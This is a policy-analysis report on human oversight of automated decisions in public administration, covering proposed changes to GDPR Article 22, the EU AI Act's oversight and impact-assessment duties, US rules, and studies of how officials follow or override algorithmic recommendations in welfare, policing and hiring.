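On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The change would have turned the right not to be subject to an automated decision into a conditional permission to make one. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of the three existing exceptions applied. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise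 than by solely automated means". At present, a lender may find it hard to show that automation is necessary if an employee could have decided.

The proposal would have changed little for a benefits office. It kept the wording of the exception for decisions authorised by law, and the new text amounted to a prohibition with exceptions, which is how the Court already treats the article. But the drafting was careless, because the paragraph that guarantees human intervention would still have referred to exceptions in paragraph 2, a paragraph the proposal removed.

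The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has wavered on the Commission's proposed amendment to Article 22. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, circulated a first compromise on 20 February that dropped the amendment and left the article unchanged. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, believed the amendment would weaken the article and welcomed its removal in its *Assessment of the first draft*.

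In April the amendment returned in a milder form. Cyprus explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that several governments had asked for a text that "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The 21 May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and corrected the cross-reference. The clarification about contracts remained in the recital.

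The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Neither the summary by SCL, a British association for technology law, nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's overview, mentions Article 22. This suggests that the Council made no dramatic change, but the May wording may not have survived. Governments changed their minds on other points over the summer. In June, Cyprus had left out a new article on using personal data for AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), but the October position includes a version of it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

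A less prominent amendment could matter more to people like Ms Lind. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who use their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This arguably covers someone who asks how a system calculated her income to win an appeal. An office could have used this wording to withhold the explanation to which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had just entitled people.

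The Council's October position is narrower. Lewis Silkin reports that a request could be excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Honest claimants should have little to fear from this. However, the recital in the Council's May draft also gave the example of requests deliberately intended to burden public authorities. Campaign groups that help hundreds of claimants send the same request might have to defend their motives, even though claimants with the same problem naturally ask the same question.

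The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and it had not done so when the Council agreed its text. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In March 2026 the heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of the year (Council of the EU, 2026), which leaves very little time. Neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft defines "solely", so regulators and courts would still have to decide how much work an official must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22.

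## What human oversight rules require of a public authority

Human oversight rules require an authority to have people who can understand an automated system, monitor it, override it and stop it while it is in use. Data protection law is concerned instead with whether a person takes part in a decision. The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight rules, but they will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Complying with them does not turn an automated decision into an official's decision.

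### Deciding and overseeing

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two roles by what happens if the official does nothing. If a refusal cannot go out until she approves it, her act is a necessary part of the decision, and they compare her to a gate. If software sends the refusal unless she stops it, she is more like a switch, because the process runs without her but she can change its course.

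A single setting can turn one role into the other. One housing office might hold each draft until an official clicks "approve", while another posts each draft after 24 hours unless an official stops it. The officials in the two offices may do identical work on an ordinary day, but if they are off sick, only the second office still posts its drafts.

Austria requires an official to approve every written decision, and Germany's section 35a and the upper levels of Canada's directive also require an official's involvement before certain decisions can be issued. An authority cannot satisfy these rules just by overseeing software well. Suppose a German housing office let software decide hardship cases while two experienced officials watched the results, with full power to intervene. The office might comply with the AI Act, but it would break section 35a because software would have exercised the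 discretion in every case the officials did not stop.

Oversight requires more than approval. An Austrian official who approves thirty drafts in a morning gives each of them legal effect, but she is not overseeing the system if she cannot tell why it proposed a refusal or how often it is wrong. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer may protect people better than the token approval that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to accept. Their criticism of Article 22 is a little harsh, since regulators and courts already refuse to count token involvement. But even an official who decides Ms Lind's case carefully sees only one outdated register entry, while an overseer who reviews a month of refusals can see that the system is refusing hundreds of people whose children have moved out.

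In many offices the same person will do both jobs. Baum and Laux accept this but warn that it is harder for her to keep a critical distance from a process she is part of. They suggest adding a second layer of oversight by someone outside the daily work, and designing software to show the official doing both jobs where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division. In a housing office, a caseworker could correct individual drafts, a senior official could look for patterns in the refusals and a compliance officer could check that both follow the law.

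The timing of an intervention determines whom it helps. If officials discover the problem with the register in a monthly review in May, the office can fix it for later applicants, but Ms Lind will already have missed April's rent. The Finnish officials who write the processing rules intervene even earlier, by limiting what the software can do. Baum and Laux count this as corrective control only if people can look at the results and revise the limits.

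### Whether the system is high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk. Point 5(a), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Housing allowance is almost certainly one of these benefits, but the fixed-rule program that calculates Ms Lind's allowance remains outside the act.

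A system that gives a benefit claimant a fraud risk score should count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. *Essential Services*, a page of examples on the European Commission's help site for the act, treats a system that flags applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if a caseworker then assesses the claim. A flag can delay or suspend a payment, so it influences access to the benefit whoever signs the decision. The same reasoning covers a model that drafts a refusal if it also proposes the outcome. A tool that only recommends which official should handle a file is not in this category.

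Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. The Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a caseworker an applicant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case. It would also exempt software that summarises medical reports, on the basis that the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before she decides.

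The exemption in that last example is fragile, because people use summaries to avoid reading everything. If caseworkers stop opening the reports, the reason for the exemption disappears, and the authority may not notice because nobody was assigned or trained to oversee the tool. The European Commission's treatment of such tools could still change, since its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) went out for comment.

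Annex III also omits much of ordinary administration. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cite bias in tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of bias in systems outside the high-risk category. The act would therefore probably not require any oversight of the decision to refuse the kiosk licence, although losing a livelihood may be worse than losing a small housing top-up.

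### What the provider must build in

A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions its own fraud-detection model and runs it under its own name is therefore both a provider and a deployer, and has the duties of both.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, so the provider would have to tell Ms Lind's housing office if the scores were less reliable for people whose households had recently changed. Ms Lind must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 87 alone is of little use for this, but if a note explains that the score rose because the register lists a second adult, she knows what to check.

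The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The British scoring systems in which officers could raise a score but not lower it would have trouble meeting this requirement if the act applied to them. The overseer must also be able to use a stop button or something similar to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". In a benefits office, freezing everything would leave people without rent money, so a safe state would presumably mean that existing payments continue and new refusals are put on hold.

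Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. A warning at the top of the screen might be enough to meet that requirement. Hiding the system's score until the official has formed her own view would do more to counter the bias, but the article does not clearly require it.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. This gives the provider some freedom to shift the work to the deployer. If its instructions require a trained official to check every flag against the original documents, the deployer has to find the staff, while the provider has a cheaper product.

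### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene in a system or stop it, but its fifth paragraph requires human confirmation before a deployer acts on a result. This paragraph covers remote biometric identification, which means picking one person out of many by their face or another bodily feature, as when police compare a camera image with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

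The word "separately" matters because a second check adds little if it relies on the first. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker relies on the first one's confirmation, the figure stays at about one in ten. Recital 73 makes the requirement fairly light, since the person operating the system can be one of the two checkers and it can be enough for the system's logs to record both checks.

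EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for two checks in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities in these areas have the most use for the technology, so the exception could cover most of the cases that matter. But it needs a basis in law, so a police chief cannot skip the second check just because it takes too long.

Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. The authorisation must come from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, within 48 hours at the latest. Police do not need it for an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. None of these rules apply to a benefits office that compares a claimant's face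 with her passport photo, because it is only confirming that she is who she claims to be.

### What the office must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of the office's own duties. The office must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In a housing office, competence has to include knowledge of housing law, since someone who understands the model but does not know the hardship clause would not see that Ms Lind's refusal was incomplete.

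This duty is stronger than the general one on AI literacy, which covers staff who use any AI system. The 2026 amendment weakened the general duty, so organisations only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until the high-risk rules apply, the general duty is the AI Act's only training requirement for Ms Lind's caseworker.

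The office must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as it controls them. Another authority keeps the population register, so the duty probably does not include correcting the entry for Ms Lind's son. But the office chooses to rely on the register without asking applicants, and it would be reasonable to hold it responsible for that choice.

The public authority must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) and suspend use of the system. The public authority must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. An office whose appeals take nine months should therefore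 keep its logs for at least that long.

Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and may not use one that its provider has not registered. They must also tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them, so Ms Lind should learn that software scored her application. A separate article gives her a right to an explanation.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

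Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public body to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses most of the systems in Annex III. The assessment must describe the procedure in which the body will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the system may affect and how it could harm them. It must also explain how the body will organise human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body must send the result to the market surveillance authority.

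For Ms Lind's office, a useful assessment would mention that the system adds up the incomes of everyone registered at an address, that registers can be out of date after people move, and that the resulting mistake most affects low-income parents of adult children. A poor assessment would note a "risk of inaccurate data" and promise human oversight, but it too might fill in every box of the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to develop.

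Since the 2026 amendment, an office can refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it where the two overlap. This avoids duplicate work, but data protection assessments tend to focus on how an office handles data and may neglect who loses money.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard, so national authorities may examine systems more strictly before using them. The paper contrasts this with providers' duties, which the act harmonises fully so that products can circulate freely. If this is right, a country could not easily require suppliers to provide a better override button, but it could require its own offices to state how many files each overseer will handle.

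### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the responsible authorities. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

The act generally applies to systems already on the market or in use before that date only if their design changes significantly from then on. If such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The ban on certain AI practices, such as some forms of social scoring, applies to older systems regardless of their design changes or intended users.

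| A housing office's situation | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| It introduces a newly developed system in March 2028 | From the first day of use |
| It has used a system since 2025 and the design stays the same | By 2 August 2030 |
| It has used a system since 2025 and the design changes significantly in June 2028 | From the change |
| In 2028 it buys an unchanged product that was first sold in the EU in early 2027 | By 2 August 2030 |

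The last row follows from a recital that applies the first unit's date to every later unit of the same type and model. An office can therefore start using a high-risk system in 2028 and have no high-risk duties for two years. The rules also give offices a reason to buy before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. A supplier could delay the duties until 2030 by leaving a fault in place, because rebuilding the model in 2028 would bring them forward. Small corrections should not have this effect, but the line between a correction and a significant change will be worth a lot of money to some suppliers.

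Member states also decide how far regulators can fine public authorities for breaking the act. In a country that rules out such fines, an office would mainly risk being ordered to stop using the system.

### The United States and New York

American federal agencies follow memoranda on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 replaced the Biden administration's rules. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, and it presumes that AI used to decide on important federal benefits is high-impact. Memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 added conditions for buying language models but did not replace these rules.

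For high-impact AI, agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Where practicable, the system must have a fail-safe that limits significant harm. Where appropriate, agencies must give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The Biden rules also required agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human, but M-25-21 dropped this requirement.

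The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply by then. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. "Principal basis" sets a higher threshold than the Commission's examples, in which a flag that merely sends a file to an official is enough. Because the memorandum is an instruction within the executive branch, claimants can hardly enforce it. It would probably not have covered MiDAS, since Michigan ran that system itself.

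New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act, signed in December 2024, came closer to combining the two roles. As signed, it required continued "meaningful human review" when state agencies used automated decision-making to deliver public assistance or in ways that would materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. Agencies had to carry out an impact assessment before using a system and at least every two years afterwards, and to stop using the system if an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes.

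The legislature amended the act in February 2025. It now focuses on an inventory of the state's AI systems, disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions, and protection of state employees' jobs. It appears to drop the general duty of human review. The original definition is still a good model for legislators elsewhere because it requires both knowledge of the system and power over the individual decision.

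### Caseload, time and the power to suspend

No provision in the AI Act, the OMB memorandum or the New York act sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. Article 26 of the AI Act expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An official with thirty drafts to handle in a four-hour morning has eight minutes for each, and a phone call to Ms Lind about her son could take all eight. Gaube and colleagues include available time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" in the AI Act includes enough time, but the Act does not specify how much.

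A fixed minimum time per case would be crude, because approving a simple claim may take one minute and deciding a hardship case an hour. A more sensible rule would limit how many proposed refusals an official handles in a day and not count approvals. National law could set this limit, or an authority could commit to one in its impact assessment.

Vague duties are also hard to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that an official attended a course and has an override button, but the office would pass even if she had no time to use the button.

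The rules are equally vague about who may suspend a system. The AI Act places the duty on the deployer as a whole, so the decision could fall to a caseworker, the head of the housing office or the mayor. A caseworker who stops the system on a suspicion may delay payments to thousands of people and have to answer for it, so she will probably correct the files she sees and leave the system running. Similarly, the tribunal members who set aside individual Robodebt debts could not stop the formula. An office needs a standing order that names the person who can suspend the system and explains how the office will pay people in the meantime.

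That person also needs to know when to act. The AI Act's test is whether there is reason to consider that the system may present a risk, and it includes no error rate. An authority could set its own, for instance by having officials re-examine 200 randomly chosen refusals each month and suspending automated refusals if more than 20 are wrong.

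## How officials use machine recommendations in practice

Oversight rules protect applicants only if officials notice when a system is wrong and change the result. Researchers have used experiments and the records of systems that public bodies have used to test whether officials do this. The findings vary a good deal with the information officials have and with how burdensome it is for them to override the system.

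*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Maria Lind's caseworker would make this second error by approving the refusal with the son's new lease in the file. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful system after seeing it fail. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes, for example about an ethnic group, and disregarding it otherwise.

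### Experiments in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

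In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than advice from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result but also found selective adherence, meaning that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They could not test this explanation because they had no results for civil servants from before the scandal.

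The comparison with an expert also limits what these experiments can establish about automation bias. If 60 per cent of participants follow a wrong prediction whether it comes from a machine or an expert, the difference between the groups is zero, but an office that relies on such predictions still has a serious problem. The participants also judged fictional teachers, without a queue of cases or a supervisor.

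Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. An officer with sound judgement will therefore resist faulty advice, but a fair system cannot correct a prejudiced officer who follows its recommendations only when they agree with her. The result on explanations raises a problem for the AI Act's assumption that understandable output helps people oversee a system.

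### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether people stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" models used neither.

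In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide without AI, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. They paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair model, and those who used the generic model favoured men instead. The generic model reversed the direction of the discrimination even though the professionals followed the models only loosely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

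The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed its recommendations just as readily as other users followed those of the fair model. Many offices would offer roughly this kind of warning as training. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

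The participants were not public officials, who have a legal duty to treat people equally. They saw only six characteristics of each applicant, whereas a caseworker would have the whole file and could phone for more information. The experiment is better evidence about how people use advice in close choices between similar applicants than about how officials handle errors they could discover by checking a document.

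### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software scored 24 pieces of data, some collected at registration and the rest in a computer-based interview. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. The third profile was for people with the most serious difficulties, and 38 per cent of local offices offered them no programme.

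*Poland*, an account by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, describes a system in which clerks could accept the computer's result or change it. It cites early statistics indicating that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked the time to consider the result in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the change.

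This figure is a popular example of rubber-stamping, but it has other possible explanations. *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a report by the Polish digital rights organisation Panoptykon Foundation, notes that staff could change a result only in exceptional circumstances. If clerks obeyed that rule, one would expect a low rate. HIIG also found that many clerks treated the software's result as final, while others used it as one part of a wider assessment and some adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's wishes.

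Clerks could adjust a result without overriding it, because they helped to produce it. When a jobseeker described the main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had to match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew the system could pick the option that led to the profile she thought was right, and the statistics would count the case as agreement with the system.

The clerks did not necessarily trust the software. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The statistics include no independent judgement of which profiles were wrong, so they do not show how many errors the clerks missed. After the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in a statute, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

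### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Staff who answer the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, corrected a tool's errors more often. They decide which calls the county should investigate. Since August 2016 the tool has scored most calls from 1 to 20, using administrative records about the family. If the predicted risk that the county will have to remove a child from home reaches 18, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

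For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, such as zeros in place of real counts, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions on 11,802 referrals. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory and 57 per cent of those marked only because of the fault.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. For calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. The home visits suggest that they were right. Social workers opened a case in more than half of the investigations in this range where the displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

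The workers took the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such calls.

These results are encouraging, but investigators still visited more than half of the families whom the tool marked by mistake. The researchers counted a score as mistaken if it differed from the score the same tool would have given with correct data, so a family with a wrongly high score may still have needed a visit because of what the caller said. The researchers could not ethically assign faulty scores at random, so other differences between the calls may explain part of the pattern.

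De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. Workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which were often correct when the tool's copy was not. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. The tool also showed them only a number, whereas a neat summary of its inputs might have discouraged them from opening the records. The study could not test any of these reasons. If prior experience did help, that is worrying for the long term, because an office that has used software for ten years will employ few people who ever decided without it.

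### When review makes decisions worse

Officials who review software proposals can add errors as well as correct them, because they sometimes overturn proposals that were right. Suppose a housing office's software proposes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and officials review them all. They catch 40 per cent of the wrong proposals, which corrects 20 and leaves 30. They also overturn 3 per cent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 28.5 new errors on average. The office now issues an average of 58.5 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if it had used the software alone.

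The officials would have to catch 28.5 of the 50 wrong proposals, or 57 per cent, to correct as many errors as they add. In general, if *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong and *f* is the share of correct proposals that officials overturn, review reduces errors only if officials catch more than *f* × (1 − *e*) / *e* of the wrong proposals. The table keeps *f* at 3 per cent.

| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Correct proposals overturned | Share of errors officials must catch to break even |
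|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 27 | 27% |
| 50 | 28.5 | 57% |
| 30 | 29.1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29.4 | Impossible |

Review by officials therefore becomes less useful as the software improves, unless the officials also become more careful about overturning correct proposals. This is consistent with a review by Michelle Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop". On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and decision tasks showed losses. The combination did worse than the better of the two where the AI outperformed the people, and did better where it did not. However, the review also found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, so an office whose officials are worse than its software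 may still get better decisions by giving them the software.

The calculation counts every error equally, although a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 proposals are refusals and 40 of the 50 errors are among them. If the same officials review only the refusals, they correct 16 wrong ones and overturn 7.8 of the 260 correct ones, which become wrongful approvals. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 42, and the officials read 700 fewer files. This is a good reason to concentrate officials' time on proposals that would harm the applicant.

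### What an override rate reveals

The number of rejected proposals is obvious evidence for the legal test of meaningful involvement, but it can mislead in both directions. In the housing office above, the software made 50 errors, and officials changed 48.5 proposals, of which 20 were wrong and 28.5 were correct. A manager who compared the 50 errors with the 48.5 changes would think the officials were doing almost exactly what they should, when they had made the results worse.

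A low rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose three offices each change 6 proposals in 1,000.

| Office | Software's errors | Errors corrected | Correct proposals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 6 | 0 | 44 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 6 | 56 |

Office A's officials are excellent reviewers, office B's miss most of the errors, and office C's would do less damage if they stopped reviewing. An inspector cannot distinguish the three offices from the override rate alone, and Poland's rate has the same limitation. Distinguishing them requires the right answers for a sample of cases, which an office can get by having experienced officials decide those cases without seeing the system's proposals.

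### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials took part at almost every stage of the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which harmed tens of thousands of parents. The state paid childcare allowance in advance and checked claims later. From 2013 the tax administration used a machine-learned model to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but was not told why they had scored high.

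That official could not do what the hotline workers in Allegheny did. She could not see that nationality had contributed to the score, and the score gave her a reason to look for problems. A search of a large enough file will usually turn up a missing signature or receipt, which would then seem to confirm the suspicion.

Small faults had severe consequences because of how officials read the law. If a parent had received €12,000 for a year and could not prove that she had paid €500 of her own contribution, the administration could reclaim the whole €12,000. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also labelled thousands of parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of ordinary payment plans.

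Some of the harm did not depend on the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of more than 200 families because it suspected the childminding agency they used. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the administration, advised in writing that it had acted unlawfully in that case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not act on the advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

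The administration never compared its selection method with random selection, so it is impossible to say how many parents random selection would have spared. The affair shows that reviewing flagged files by hand is a weak safeguard when the selection is discriminatory and the reviewers apply an unlawfully harsh rule. Under that rule, more attentive reviewers would probably just have found more missing receipts.

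### Green's review of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveys 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 are proposed or enacted laws, eight are sets of guidance, and ten concern two controversial kinds of risk assessment tool in the United States. He concludes that the great majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these documents ask of them.

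Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all for a serious decision, and to give evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval of this justification.

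His first claim needs some qualification, because the Allegheny workers did correct errors under favourable conditions. The second seems plausible, but a survey of policy documents cannot test it, since it covers what governments required and not what agencies did. His evidence also does not address officials' tasks other than catching errors, such as hearing the applicant.

Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. Poland's labour ministry would have had to show, before 2014, that a clerk could recognise a wrong profile and had the time and permission to change it. An office can get some of this evidence by testing its staff on old cases with known answers, but the results may not hold when the same people have thirty files to finish by noon.

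### Language models

Most of the studies above concern scores and simple recommendations. In 2026 Jennah Gosciak, Eric Giannella, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a randomised experiment on chatbots. Caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits, answered difficult multiple-choice questions about benefit rules. Those without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. The others saw chatbot suggestions, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent.

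The best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent. The caseworkers were therefore rejecting many correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions sharply lowered accuracy, by two-thirds on easy questions. Because the same caseworkers relied too little on a good chatbot and too much on a bad one, a general instruction to "trust it more" or "trust it less" is of little use.

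Each question had one correct answer that the researchers knew, so the experiment reveals little about discretion. The participants also advised applicants rather than deciding their claims.

A hiring experiment at the University of Washington tested something closer to a discretionary choice. The researchers simulated language models' recommendations so that they could control the racial bias in them. According to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in the trade magazine HRD, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were qualified and had equal credentials. Participants given no AI advice or neutral advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. Those given severely biased advice followed it around 90 per cent of the time.

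That is far more than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. One reason may be that the candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no grounds to reject the recommendation and followed it. Many hardship cases are similarly balanced. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and people who hire for a living might have behaved differently.

Governments have mostly measured effects other than the quality of officials' decisions. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant based on a language model, and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial did not measure whether their decisions about individual people got better or worse.

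None of these three studies followed officials who sign real decisions drafted by a language model. Some errors are probably harder to spot in a draft than in a score, because the wrong household size can appear in a fluent letter that cites the right statute.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for a meal. Some chose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with only adding explanations. Participants liked them least, which matters if officials can bypass them.

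Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to deciding first in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In the housing office, deciding first could raise the share of errors that officials catch from 40 to 60 per cent, but also the share of correct proposals they overturn from 3 to 4 per cent. The office would still issue 58 wrong decisions, made up of 20 missed errors and 38 overturned correct proposals. Deciding first also removes most of the time savings that led the office to buy the software, so it makes more sense for proposed refusals, or for a sample, than for every case.

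Another remedy is to plant cases with wrong recommendations among the real ones, because people are bad at finding things that rarely occur. In an experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained a tool, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage partly for this reason.

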